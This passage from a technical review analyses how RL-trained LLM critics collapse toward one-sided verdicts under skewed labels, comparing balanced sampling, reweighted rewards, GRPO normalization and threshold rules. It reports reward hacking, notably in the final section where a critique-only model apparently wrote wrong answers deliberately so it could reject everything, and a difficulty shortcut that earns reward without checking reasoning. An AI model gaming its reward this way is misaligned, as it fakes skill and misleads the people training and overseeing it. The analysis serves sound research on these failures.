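| AIME 2024 | 48.9 vs. 90.2 | 75.6 vs. 83.7 | 58.8 vs. 85.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.9 vs. 67.1 | 55.2 vs. 67.7 | 58.4 vs. 63.8 |

All three critics beat a constant verdict on MATH500, whose problems resemble the training data. On AIME 2024 and GPQA, where most solutions are incorrect, rejecting everything would have scored higher. The critics therefore accept many wrong solutions to hard problems. The smallest scored 48.9% on AIME, so it must have accepted at least 46% of its incorrect solutions. The critics can still be useful, since a constant verdict can't guide a revision.

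### Bare verdicts without reasoning

Even with balanced labels, the critic collapsed in a different way when the team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with extended reasoning turned off during verification. Within 100 training steps, its average response shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing, and it wrote only "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". It ended up clearly less accurate than the version that reasoned first.

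This critic stopped explaining its verdicts, but the paper doesn't report that it began giving the same verdict every time. StepWiser's critic also stopped writing an analysis when the team trained it to give only a verdict, and it too became less accurate despite balanced labels.

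## Second-order rollout: the incentive derived, and two repairs compared

None of CoVerRL's ablations removes balancing alone, but Yang, Wang and colleagues come closer to testing its effect. Like CoVerRL, they train one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions, but they take their labels from reference answers instead of a majority vote. They derive why a surplus of incorrect solutions should push the critic toward rejection, then compare two repairs on a 7-billion-parameter model.

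### One model that solves and critiques

In each training step of GC-RL (generation and critique reinforcement learning), the model first writes five solutions to every question in a batch, which is the first-order rollout. A filter selects some of these solutions and stores them in a cache. The model then writes five critiques of each solution in a batch from the cache, which is the second-order rollout. A correct solution earns a reward of 1, a critique with the right verdict earns 0.7, and a single update uses both.

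The same model is also the solver, so the label ratio changes as it improves. About 10% of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions were correct early in training and about 45% late in training, so incorrect solutions stayed in the majority throughout. The early skew was much larger than the one that made Mirror-Critique's critic drift, where 75% of solutions were labeled incorrect.

The critic doesn't start from nothing. Before the reinforcement learning, the model imitates 1,339 critiques by GPT-5, all of which have the right verdict.

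### What the critic gains by rejecting more

Let E be the share of correct solutions, with P1 and P2 again the critic's recalls on correct and incorrect ones. The expected reward for a critique in training is

R = 0.7[E·P1 + (1 − E)·P2].

On a validation set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the expected reward would be

V = 0.35(P1 + P2).

The derivation uses V to eliminate P2. Rearranging the second equation gives 0.7·P2 = 2V − 0.7·P1, and putting this into the first gives

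R = 0.7·E·P1 + (1 − E)(2V − 0.7·P1)
= 0.7(2E − 1)·P1 + 2(1 − E)·V.

Yang, Wang and colleagues then assume that E and V barely change from one training step to the next. The second term is then a constant, and the critic can raise its reward only by changing P1. When E is below one half, 2E − 1 is negative, so the reward rises as P1 falls. Because V is fixed, P2 must rise by the same amount, and the critic rejects more solutions of both kinds. The paper calls the reward proportional to P1, but it is strictly linear in P1 with a constant added, which doesn't affect the direction of the incentive.

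Suppose the critic moves 0.1 from P1 to P2, for example from 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.8. At E = 0.1, the expected reward rises by 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056. At E = 0.45, it rises by 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007. The incentive is therefore eight times as strong early in training as late in training.

The factor 2E − 1 also appeared in the calculation for Mirror-Critique, which assumed a critic with no skill. Such a critic accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often, so its P1 and P2 add up to 1. The new derivation extends the result to a critic with some skill, as long as P1 + P2 stays fixed.

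### How safe the fixed sum is

The assumption that P1 and P2 trade off comes from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. The team asked models to reconsider their own answers and measured how often they kept right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. These rates measure self-correction rather than verdicts, since a model can notice an error and still fail to fix it.

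With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing only the prompt did produce a trade-off. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and corrected 29.3% of its wrong ones. A prompt encouraging confidence changed these to 96.2% and 14.6%, and one encouraging criticism changed them to 67.8% and 48.7%. The two rates summed to 120.2, 110.8 and 116.5, so even here the total wasn't constant, though it varied much less than either rate.

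Training changed the sum far more. The closest match to a critic's verdicts is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because correcting a wrong answer there only means switching it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in four ways:

| Training examples | Right answers kept (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers, no revision | 75.8 | 42.8 | 118.6 |
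| Only right answers to keep | 99.1 | 1.0 | 100.1 |
| Only wrong answers to correct | 1.3 | 98.9 | 100.2 |
| A mixture of both | 83.7 | 57.8 | 141.5 |

Training on entirely one-sided data made the model keep or switch almost everything, even though it learned by imitation and not from a reward. Both rates rose when the data included both kinds of example. The sum of the two rates ranged from 100 to 141.5, so it is not a constant of the model. This doesn't contradict the derivation, which requires the sum to stay constant only between neighboring steps, but a collapse takes many steps, over which the sum could change.

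The sum of P1 and P2 also can't stay fixed through a collapse unless the critic has no skill. A critic that always rejects has a P1 of 0 and a P2 of 1, which add up to 1. A critic that starts at 0.75 on both has a sum of 1.5. If that sum never changed, P2 would reach its maximum of 1 when P1 had fallen to 0.5, and the critic would gain nothing by rejecting more. Taken literally, the derivation implies that a skilled critic will reject more often but won't collapse.

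The fixed-sum assumption can be relaxed, though the paper does not do this. Suppose that giving up a little P1 gains the critic k times as much P2, so that a fixed sum means k = 1. The reward rises whenever k is greater than E/(1 − E). At E = 0.1 this threshold is 0.11, so the reward would rise even if the critic lost 9 points of recall on correct solutions to gain just over 1 point on incorrect ones. At E = 0.45 the threshold is 0.82. The early incentive to reject therefore survives even if the assumption is badly wrong, but the late one could disappear if rejecting more loses slightly more recall on correct solutions than it gains on incorrect ones.

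### The filter and the reweighted reward

For each question, the filter discards all five solutions if they are all correct or all incorrect. Otherwise it picks one correct and one incorrect solution at random and stores both. The critic then trains on equal numbers of each, so E is 0.5 and the factor 2E − 1 is zero. As in RefCritic, each correct solution is paired with an incorrect one to the same question. The filter also limits critiques to at most ten per question, compared with 25 if all five solutions were critiqued five times each.

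The other repair keeps a random sample of solutions and changes the rewards. Accepting a correct solution earns 0.35/E, and rejecting an incorrect one earns 0.35/(1 − E). The expected reward becomes

E·P1·0.35/E + (1 − E)·P2·0.35/(1 − E) = 0.35(P1 + P2).

This equals V, the expected reward on a balanced set with the original reward of 0.7. At E = 0.1, the two rewards are 3.5 and about 0.39. Rejecting everything earns 0.9 × 0.39 = 0.35 on average, and accepting everything earns 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Perfect verdicts earn 0.7. The reward gives no incentive to trade one recall for the other, but improving either still raises the expected reward. The paper's own conclusion, that there is no incentive to raise or lower either recall, is therefore too broad.

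Unlike the filter, reweighting needs a good estimate of E, which changes throughout training. Suppose 10% of the solutions under review are correct but the trainer uses an estimate of 15%. The expected reward is then 0.35(0.67·P1 + 1.06·P2), which again favors rejection. This error could easily arise if the trainer measured E on new solutions while the critic judged cached ones from an earlier, weaker solver. The paper doesn't explain how the team estimated E.

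### Results for the 7-billion-parameter model

The team built its critique test by sampling ten solutions to each question from each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They dropped questions whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, then kept one of each kind for every remaining question. These are the averages over five benchmarks, in percent:

| Solutions used for critique training | Critique accuracy | Solving accuracy |
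| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 74.9 | 57.3 |
| Random sample, reweighted rewards | 77.4 | 58.0 |
| Filtered | 78.6 | 59.3 |

For critiques, the ranking is the same on all five benchmarks, and reweighting closes about two thirds of the gap between random sampling and the filter. For solving, it closes a little over a third. The differences are small, and the team reports only one score per setting. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the filter's 2.5-point lead in solving is one problem.

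Training on solutions alone gave a solving accuracy of 56.7%. Adding critiques raised this by only 0.6 points when the critiqued solutions were randomly sampled, and by 2.6 points when they were filtered. A critic trained only on critiques, with balanced labels and a fixed set of solutions, scored 73.8% at judging solutions, slightly below even the unbalanced critic. For this model, learning to solve problems apparently helped the critic at least as much as balancing its labels did.

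Random sampling didn't cause a full collapse. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, an accuracy of 74.9% means that P1 and P2 add up to about 150%. P2 can't exceed 100%, so the critic must have accepted at least about half of the correct solutions on average. On Minerva, its worst benchmark, it scored 63.3% and must have accepted at least 27% of them.

The paper says that a critic trained on random samples has a lower P1 and a higher P2, but the comparison gives only overall accuracy, so it doesn't confirm even the direction of these differences. Overall accuracy depends only on P1 + P2, which the derivation holds fixed, so it wouldn't have changed if one recall had fallen by as much as the other rose. The critic's accuracy fell by 3.7 points, so either its P1 fell by more than its P2 rose, or it learned less about telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

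The fixed-skill model from the earlier sections indicates roughly how large a tilt would be needed. Suppose the filtered critic judges 78.6% of both correct and incorrect solutions rightly. A critic with the same skill would drop to 74.9% accuracy if it tilted toward rejection, accepting only 60% of correct solutions and rejecting 90% of incorrect ones. But when 45% of solutions are correct, as late in training, the model predicts a much milder tilt. The critic would accept about 75% of correct solutions and reject about 81% of incorrect ones, which would lower accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Either a strong tilt from early in training persisted, or the unbalanced critic also ended up with less skill. Separate recalls for correct and incorrect solutions would help decide between these explanations.

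### How much of the filter's lead comes from balance

The filter changes both the label ratio and which questions the critic sees. When 10% of solutions are correct overall, 59% of questions should have five incorrect solutions out of five if every question is equally hard, and more if difficulty varies. The filter discards all of these questions, which by the same calculation supply at least two thirds of the incorrect solutions in a random sample. Late in training the filter is less selective and may keep up to 93% of questions.

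Discarding questions the solver never solves can help a critic for reasons unrelated to the overall label ratio. In an extreme example, the solver never solves 80 of 100 questions and solves the other 20 half the time, so 10% of its solutions are correct. A critic could learn to recognize the hard questions, reject every solution to them, and accept every solution to the rest. It would accept all correct solutions and reject 89% of incorrect ones. With reweighted rewards, it would earn an average of 0.66 out of a possible 0.70 without checking any reasoning. On a test with one correct and one incorrect solution to each of the 20 solvable questions, it would score 50%.

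Reweighting removes the reward for a constant verdict but leaves this shortcut in place, so the shortcut earns more than a constant verdict. Without reweighting, the shortcut and rejecting everything would both earn 0.63. The filter's matched pairs remove the shortcut.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, provide evidence that this matters. They trained a critic with PPO on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model, which attempted each problem 16 times. They dropped problems with only correct or only incorrect solutions, arguing that these teach the critic to be optimistic about easy problems and pessimistic about hard ones. Unlike Yang, Wang and colleagues, they didn't report keeping equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to the remaining problems. Their critic reached 94.5% accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024. A critic trained on all the problems did worse, and the gap grew as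 training continued.

Shi and Jin don't give the label ratio before or after dropping those problems, so a change in that ratio may have contributed to their result too. Still, their experiment makes it likely that some of the filter's lead over reweighting comes from the choice of questions.

The test also somewhat favors the filter, since the team built both by nearly the same rule. The filtered critic is trained and tested on matched pairs, while the other two critics spend much of their training on the kinds of questions the test excludes. The amount of critique training may also differ; the paper doesn't say how many randomly sampled solutions the critic judged per step.

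Two more runs would separate these effects. One would drop the questions whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect, but keep the remaining solutions in their natural proportions. The other would keep every question and sample equal total numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If balance accounts for most of the benefit, the second run should come close to the filter's score.

### Whether the class weights reached the update

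Reweighting has a further problem that the paper doesn't discuss. It balances the expected reward, but GRPO trains on advantages instead of raw rewards, and its standard form divides by the group's standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, states that, in general, multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged.

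The following check applies that rule to the class weights and is not part of the paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues. Suppose a group contains five critiques of one solution. The solution has only one label, so every right verdict in the group earns the same reward, w, and every wrong one earns 0. If k of G verdicts are right, the average is wk/G and the standard deviation is w√(k(G − k))/G. The advantage of a right verdict is then

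(w − wk/G) / (w√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k).

The weight w cancels. If two of five critiques accept a correct solution, each acceptance gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each rejection about −0.82, whether the reward for accepting is 0.7 or 3.5. With groups like this, the reweighted and unweighted runs would differ only through chance and a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

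The pressure from the label ratio would remain. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximizes something close to arcsin(√t), averaged over prompts, where t is the chance of a rewarded answer. Take a critic with no skill that accepts every solution with probability p. Its chance of a reward is p on a correct solution and 1 − p on an incorrect one. Since arcsin(√(1 − p)) = π/2 − arcsin(√p), the average becomes

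(2E − 1)·arcsin(√p) + (1 − E)·π/2.

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first contains the same factor, 2E − 1, as the paper's derivation. At E = 0.1, the critic still gains by rejecting more, however large the nominal reward for accepting a correct solution is.

So the value of reweighting depends on how the team formed its groups, and the evidence on this is mixed. The team used verl, an open-source training framework. A July 2026 copy of its code computes the average and standard deviation for each group and divides by the standard deviation unless the user turns this off. verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025) defines a group as the outputs sampled for one prompt. A critique prompt contains one question and one solution, so by default the five critiques of a solution would form their own group, and the weights would cancel. The paper's list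 of training settings doesn't mention turning off the division.

But the paper also says that responses and critiques are "mixed into the same group" before the trainer computes their advantages. If critiques of correct and incorrect solutions shared a group, they would be divided by the same standard deviation, which would preserve the ratio between their reward weights. At E = 0.1, a right verdict on a correct solution would keep nine times the reward of a right verdict on an incorrect one, offsetting the nine-to-one label ratio. It's unclear how such groups would work, because the cached solutions may belong to questions that aren't in the current batch. The sentence could also just mean that one update uses both kinds of output. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle this.

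The results suggest that the weights had some effect. Reweighting raised critique accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 1.2 to 4.4 points. Giving unequal rewards for the two verdicts also changed the critic's behavior, which shouldn't happen if the weights cancel. Mixed groups, or a run without the division, would explain both findings. The gain from reweighting could still be due to chance, because all five benchmarks test the same trained model.

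If the groups were mixed, reweighting could also have interfered with learning to solve problems. A group might contain five solutions, one of them correct, and five critiques of a correct solution, three of which accept it. At E = 0.1, the rewards would be 1 for the correct solution and 3.5 for each acceptance, with an average of 1.15. The correct solution would be below average and get a negative advantage, though a less negative one than the incorrect solutions. With the ordinary reward of 0.7 for each acceptance, the average would be 0.31 and the correct solution would get a positive advantage. This may be one reason reweighting improved solving less than the filter did.

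Developers who want to use class weights with GRPO can avoid the cancellation by turning off the division by the standard deviation, which takes one setting in verl. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick show that turning it off changes the size of the update from the standard deviation to its square, and a class weight then multiplies the update directly. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, or apply the class weight to the advantages after the division.

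*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, argues that dividing by each group's standard deviation helps even out updates in tasks with one objective, such as mathematical reasoning, but distorts training when the sizes of the rewards express priorities. A critic's class weights express such a priority, even though its task is mathematical. Balanced sampling avoids this distortion because it changes how many groups of each label the critic sees without changing the rewards within each group.

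## Unequal rewards and class-weighted losses

The class weights in Yang, Wang and colleagues' second repair are meant to cancel a skewed label ratio. A designer can also use unequal rewards to make a critic deliberately strict or lenient. A strict critic suits a system that trains a solver on whatever the critic accepts, because each wrong acceptance rewards the solver for an error. For a first screening, a lenient critic is better, because a later check can catch a wrong acceptance but can't recover a correct solution that the critic rejected.

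### The threshold rule

Suppose a critic has read a solution and puts the probability that it is correct at q. Rightly accepting a correct solution earns a, rightly rejecting an incorrect one earns b, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. The expected reward is a·q for accepting and b(1 − q) for rejecting, so accepting pays more when

q > b/(a + b).

Equal rewards put the threshold at 0.5. If the reward for a correct rejection is three times the reward for a correct acceptance, the threshold is 0.75. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the classical form of this rule, which it credits to Elkan. In that form, the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative costs. The two versions match because a wrong acceptance (a false positive) forfeits the reward b for a correct rejection, and a wrong rejection (a false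 negative) forfeits the reward a for a correct acceptance.

Some schemes also penalize wrong verdicts. If a wrong acceptance loses c and a wrong rejection loses d, the threshold becomes (b + c)/(a + b + c + d). The threshold depends only on the gap between the rewards for the right and wrong verdicts on each kind of solution. For example, a scheme that scores any right verdict 1, a wrong rejection −1 and a wrong acceptance −3 has a threshold of 4/6, or 0.67. Rewarding right rejections twice as much as right acceptances, with no penalties, gives the same threshold.

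The label ratio enters through q. Let q₀ be the probability that the critic would give if half of all solutions were correct, so that q₀ reflects only what it found in the solution. If the true share of correct solutions is s, Bayes' rule gives

q/(1 − q) = [s/(1 − s)] · [q₀/(1 − q₀)],

and the critic should accept when

q₀ > b(1 − s)/(a·s + b(1 − s)).

With equal rewards, the right-hand side is 1 − s, so when a quarter of the solutions are correct, the critic gains by accepting only if q₀ is above 0.75. If the rewards are instead inverse to class frequency, with a = 1/s and b = 1/(1 − s), then a·s and b(1 − s) both equal 1, and the threshold on q₀ is 0.5 for any label ratio. The corresponding threshold on q is s, so the critic accepts any solution that looks more likely to be correct than the average one.

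A designer who has imbalanced data and also wants a strict or lenient critic can multiply the two adjustments, setting the rewards to a/s and b/(1 − s). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on evaluating medical classifiers, combines class shares and error costs in a single threshold in the same way.

### The 0.6 and 0.8 reward pairs

Yang, Wang and colleagues normally give a reward of 0.7 for either correct verdict. To make the critic reject when it is uncertain, they lowered the reward for a correct acceptance to 0.6 and raised the reward for a correct rejection to 0.8, which moves the threshold for accepting from 0.5 to 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. They then swapped the two rewards, which moves the threshold to 0.43.

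They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each pair and compared the results with those from the usual reward. On MATH-500 and the other four benchmarks, the strict pair raised precision and lowered recall, and the lenient pair did the reverse. They show the sizes of these changes only in charts. The directions fit the rule if precision and recall treat correct solutions as the positive class, since a critic that rejects more would gain recall if incorrect solutions were the positive class.

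Under the fixed-skill model from the earlier sections, the changes should be modest. This team's best critic has an average accuracy of 78.6%. If a critic had that accuracy on both correct and incorrect solutions, the strict pair would lead it to accept 74% of correct solutions and reject 83% of incorrect ones. On balanced data, its precision of acceptance would rise from 79% to 81%. Under the lenient pair, it would accept 83% of correct solutions and reject 74% of incorrect ones, and precision would fall to 76%. The changes are small because moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.57 affects the verdict only on solutions that fall between those values.

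Unequal rewards and unequal label counts are interchangeable in these calculations. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (2021) includes a lemma on how much to multiply the number of negative examples to move a threshold to a chosen value. For a critic, rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 on balanced data create the same incentive as equal rewards on data with 43% correct solutions. The lenient pair corresponds to 57% correct, close to the 56.5% in StepWiser's example of imbalanced steps, so rewards that only mildly bias a skilled critic may seriously damage a weak one.

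The same team tried another reward that could move the threshold unintentionally. To favor critiques with sound content, they had the model revise its solution after each critique and added a bonus if the revised answer was right. The bonus was 0.1 after an acceptance and 0.7 after a rejection, whether or not the verdict was right. To illustrate the effect, I assume made-up revision rates: a right answer stays right 95% of the time after an acceptance and 70% after a rejection, and a wrong answer becomes right 5% and 20% of the time. Including the 0.7 reward for a right verdict, accepting a correct solution earns 0.795 and rejecting it earns 0.49, a gap of 0.305. Rejecting an incorrect solution earns 0.84 and accepting it earns 0.005, a gap of 0.835. The threshold for accepting is therefore 0.835/1.14, or 0.73, which is stricter than under the pair of rewards the team designed to be strict.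 Other revision rates would also raise the threshold unless rejections rarely led to right answers. The bonus improved both solving and critiquing, but the team measured critiques by overall accuracy, so a shift toward rejection could have gone unnoticed.

### A heavier penalty for wrong acceptances

In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) make their critic strict by penalizing wrong acceptances more than wrong rejections, because the critic is mainly meant to stop wrong answers that many of the solver's attempts agree on. As in CoVerRL, one model is both solver and critic, and its labels come from majority votes. The critic substitutes a candidate answer back into the problem and ends with True or False.

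The critic's false-positive ratio stayed high throughout training with equal penalties but fell to about 0.6 with the heavier penalty. This ratio is more likely to be the share of the critic's errors that are wrong acceptances than the share of wrong answers it accepts, because Li and colleagues also report that its overall error rate fell to a negligible level. When the solver is confident, the critic judges the three most popular answers, of which at most one can be correct. A critic that erred at the same rate on correct and incorrect answers would then have a ratio of at least 0.67, so a critic with a ratio of 0.6 would lean only slightly toward rejection.

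The threshold rule would predict a stronger lean. Because at least two thirds of these labels are "incorrect", the threshold on q₀ would be 0.67 or higher even with equal rewards, and the penalty raises it further. The team doesn't report a collapse, perhaps because its critic was skilled enough from the start. The experiments mainly used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### LaSeR: a class-weighted loss on one token

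Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, train a solver to assess its own solutions without writing a critique. When a solution ends, the model still assigns a probability to every token that could come next. LaSeR looks up one of these, the probability of a marker that the model otherwise never uses, and turns it into a score:

r = β(log p − c).

Here p is the marker's probability after the solution, c is its average log-probability in the starting model, and β is a constant set to 0.1. For the 7-billion-parameter models, c is −23, so p starts at about one in ten billion and the score near 0. Training pulls the score toward 1 after correct solutions and toward 0 after incorrect ones. A score of 1 requires a log-probability of −13, which is a probability of about one in 440,000, so the marker remains very unlikely to appear in the model's output. A score above 0.5 counts as accepting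 the solution.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. For the best possible policy under that penalty, an output's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new model to that under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every output. That term is nearly zero here because the starting model almost never produces the marker. The trainer can therefore fit the score directly to the label instead of sampling and rewarding verdicts. It adds the squared error, (r − label)², to the solver's ordinary GRPO loss with a weight of 0.1.

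A skewed label ratio causes trouble here too. Among scores that ignore the solution, the one with the lowest squared error is s, the share of correct solutions. If 80% are correct, that score is 0.8, and the model accepts everything. If 20% are correct, it is 0.2, and the model rejects everything. To prevent this, the trainer counts the correct solutions (N_c) and incorrect solutions (N_i) in each update and multiplies their squared errors by

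w_c = (N_c + N_i)/(2N_c) and w_i = (N_c + N_i)/(2N_i).

With 800 correct and 200 incorrect solutions, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, so each class has a total weight of 500. The best constant score is now 0.5, which is the threshold. For a solution that is correct with probability q, the score that minimizes the weighted error is above 0.5 when q is above s, the share of correct solutions (0.8 here). Inverse-frequency rewards give the same cutoff for q.

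These weights have two advantages over class weights in GRPO. They multiply the loss itself, so dividing by a group's standard deviation can't cancel them. The method also samples no verdicts, so it has no unanimous groups. If an incorrect solution gets a score of 0.9, the error and the correction are both large, however one-sided the model has become.

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested the weights by training Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B with and without them. The model had already learned to solve mathematics by reinforcement learning. They report that weighting made the model's self-assessments less biased toward the more common label, while solving accuracy stayed high. Their curves show the solver's reward and an F1 score that combines the accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions. The curves don't show the two accuracies separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from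 the rarer label.

The final test results allow estimates of both recalls for the weighted model. The table shows percentages on MATH500, using each model's solving accuracy as the share of correct solutions. The first two models judged their solutions by writing an assessment, and the third used the marker's score.

| Model | Overall accuracy | F1 | Recall on correct (estimate) | Recall on incorrect (estimate) |
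| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 79.6 | 26.7 | 94 | 16 |
| After GRPO on solving only | 52.9 | 57.1 | 50 | 66 |
| After LaSeR with class weights | 90.1 | 87.2 | 92 | 83 |

The starting model accepted nearly every solution. LaSeR greatly improved its recall on incorrect solutions while barely lowering its recall on correct ones. A shift in threshold can't do that, so the model must have become better at telling the two apart.

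The balance didn't carry over to harder problems. On AIME 2024, the same model had an accuracy of 87.2% and an F1 of 64.6, which implies that it accepted only about 49% of correct solutions and rejected at least 96% of incorrect ones. The weights balance the labels across each update but not within each problem, so the model can still predict a label from the problem's difficulty.

Training the self-assessment didn't harm the solver. Averaged over five benchmarks, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B solved 45.5% of problems after LaSeR and 45.0% after GRPO alone. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42.7% and 41.8%, respectively. LaSeR also uses the self-assessment score as part of the solver's training signal, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the class weights. Giving the self-assessment loss more weight relative to the solver's loss did make solving worse.

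*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a similar loss with an adjustable weight. A small network learns to predict from a model's internal activations whether an intermediate answer is correct. Most of these answers are correct, so the loss on correct ones is multiplied by wα, where w is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of correct ones, and α is a factor that the designer chooses. If 80% of the answers are correct, w is 0.25. Accepting when the network's output is above 0.5 then means accepting when q is above 1/(1 + 0.25α). This threshold is 0.8, the balanced value, when α is 1, and a more lenient 0.67 when α is 2.

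### ReCrit: four outcomes after criticism

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, apply unequal rewards to a model that receives criticism. The model answers a science question, gets a message that challenges its answer, asks for a check or expresses support, and then answers again. It gives no verdict, so it isn't a critic in the sense used so far, but it must still judge whether its first answer was right. The reward depends on both answers:

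| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Xu and colleagues give the largest weights to correcting a wrong answer and to changing a right answer to a wrong one, because these outcomes determine whether the criticism helped or did harm. Keeping a right answer is desirable but, in their view, less informative than fixing an error. Leaving a wrong answer unchanged usually reflects the limits of the model's knowledge, and a heavy penalty for it could train the model to change answers whether or not they are wrong.

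The threshold rule also applies here, with one addition. Let q be the probability that the first answer is right, and r the chance that replacing a wrong answer produces a right one. Keeping the answer earns 0.6q − 0.1(1 − q) on average. Replacing it earns −q + (1.1r − 0.1)(1 − q). Keeping pays more when

1.6q > 1.1r(1 − q).

If r is 0.5, the model should keep any answer with more than a 26% chance of being right. A plain reward for the final answer would set this threshold at 33%. The weights therefore favor keeping the answer, which counters the tendency of language models to give in when a user objects.

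Raising the penalty for leaving a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.4 would lower the threshold to 30% and so encourage more replacements. The experimental results only partly match this prediction. Adding a penalty of 0.1 raised the share of questions corrected from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, the model spoiled more right answers, as expected, but it also corrected far fewer wrong ones. A lower threshold can't explain the drop in corrections, so the heavier penalty probably also made the replacements worse.

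The team added the parts of the reward one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model. These are the averages over three sets of questions in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science, as percentages of all questions:

| Training | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
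| Reward based on both answers | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
| Same, with the four weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |

Most of the improvement came from looking at both answers. The weights then reduced the number of spoiled answers by a third with few corrections lost, which is consistent with a stricter threshold for replacing an answer. But the evidence is thin. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 620 questions in total, and the drop in spoiled answers amounts to roughly seven of them.

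Rewarding a correction with 1.0 and a right answer that stays right with 0.6 could also train the model to start with a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues limit this risk by directing the update mainly at the second answer. The 9-billion-parameter model's first answers didn't get worse, with average accuracy at 45.3% before training and 46.6% in the full system.

### Skill, noise and a changing ratio

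Weights move a threshold, but they don't help a critic tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a strict threshold needs a skilled critic. In the fixed-skill model, take a critic that starts out right with probability t on both kinds of solution. When the incentive favors rejection, it ends up rejecting everything if

t/(1 − t) < √(b(1 − s)/(a·s)).

For the 0.6/0.8 pair on balanced data, this happens below 54%. A designer who wants the critic to accept only solutions with at least a 90% chance of being correct must set b to nine times a, which raises the cutoff to 75%. The 7-billion-parameter critic that Yang, Wang and colleagues trained on critiques alone averaged 73.8%, so in this model such a reward would turn it into an always-reject critic.

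Training with balanced rewards and choosing the threshold afterwards is probably safer. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes thresholding, which tries each available probability as the threshold on a validation set and keeps the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. This can be done with LaSeR's score or with the share of accepting critiques in Mirror-Critique. The designer can then make the critic stricter without retraining it or creating an incentive to settle on one verdict. But this works only if the scores vary. If a critic's 16 critiques of each solution always agree, every share is 0 or 1, and no intermediate threshold would change the verdicts.

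Large weights on a rare label also make updates noisier. In a batch of 1,000 solutions of which 100 are correct, inverse-frequency weights give those 100 half of the total influence. If individual solutions are about equally noisy, a weighted batch of n solutions, with a fraction s correct, is as noisy as a balanced batch of 4s(1 − s)n solutions. That is 360 solutions in this example, and about 40 if only 1% are correct. Discarding 800 of the incorrect solutions would leave a balanced batch of 200, so weighting gives less noisy updates from the same batch, though the trainer has to process all 1,000 solutions.

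Finally, the weights have to be updated as the label ratio changes. If a trainer fixed inverse-frequency weights when 10% of solutions were correct, the threshold on q₀ would fall to 0.12 by the time 45% were correct. Weights meant to prevent an always-reject collapse would then push the critic to accept almost everything. LaSeR avoids this by recounting the labels in every update.

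## One-sided verdicts whose cause is not the label ratio

Balanced sampling and class weights adjust the balance of labels. They work if the critic can't influence which solutions it judges and its reward depends on whether its verdict matches the label. Some training methods don't meet one of these conditions, and critics trained with them can become one-sided even if the initial dataset was balanced.

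### Wrong answers that the model supplies itself

Besides training one model to both solve and critique, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on critiques alone, with no reward for solving. One version judged a fixed, balanced set of solutions sampled in advance, and the other judged fresh solutions that it wrote during training. The second version showed severe reward hacking, in which the model seemed to write wrong answers deliberately and then call every solution incorrect.

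These are the team's MATH-500 results, in percent:

| Training | Solving | Critiquing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of GPT-5 critiques only | 55.6 | not given |
| Then critiques alone, on fixed balanced solutions | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Then solving alone | 75.4 | not given |
| Then both, on fresh filtered solutions | 77.6 | 84.6 |

The scores for critique-only training on fresh solutions appear only in a chart, but the team says that fixed solutions did significantly better.

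The earlier derivation for skewed labels treated E, the share of correct solutions, as nearly constant from one step to the next, but a model that writes its own solutions can change E. The expected reward for a critique is 0.7[E·P1 + (1 − E)·P2], so its slope with respect to E is 0.7(P1 − P2). Once the critic is better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones, its expected reward rises as E falls, and a lower E strengthens the incentive to reject.

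When no solutions are correct, rejecting everything earns the full 0.7, the same as a perfect critic. A critic that judges both correct and incorrect solutions with 80.5% accuracy would score higher by rejecting everything once fewer than 19.5% of solutions are correct. Writing only correct solutions and accepting them all would also earn 0.7, but wrong answers are much easier to write.

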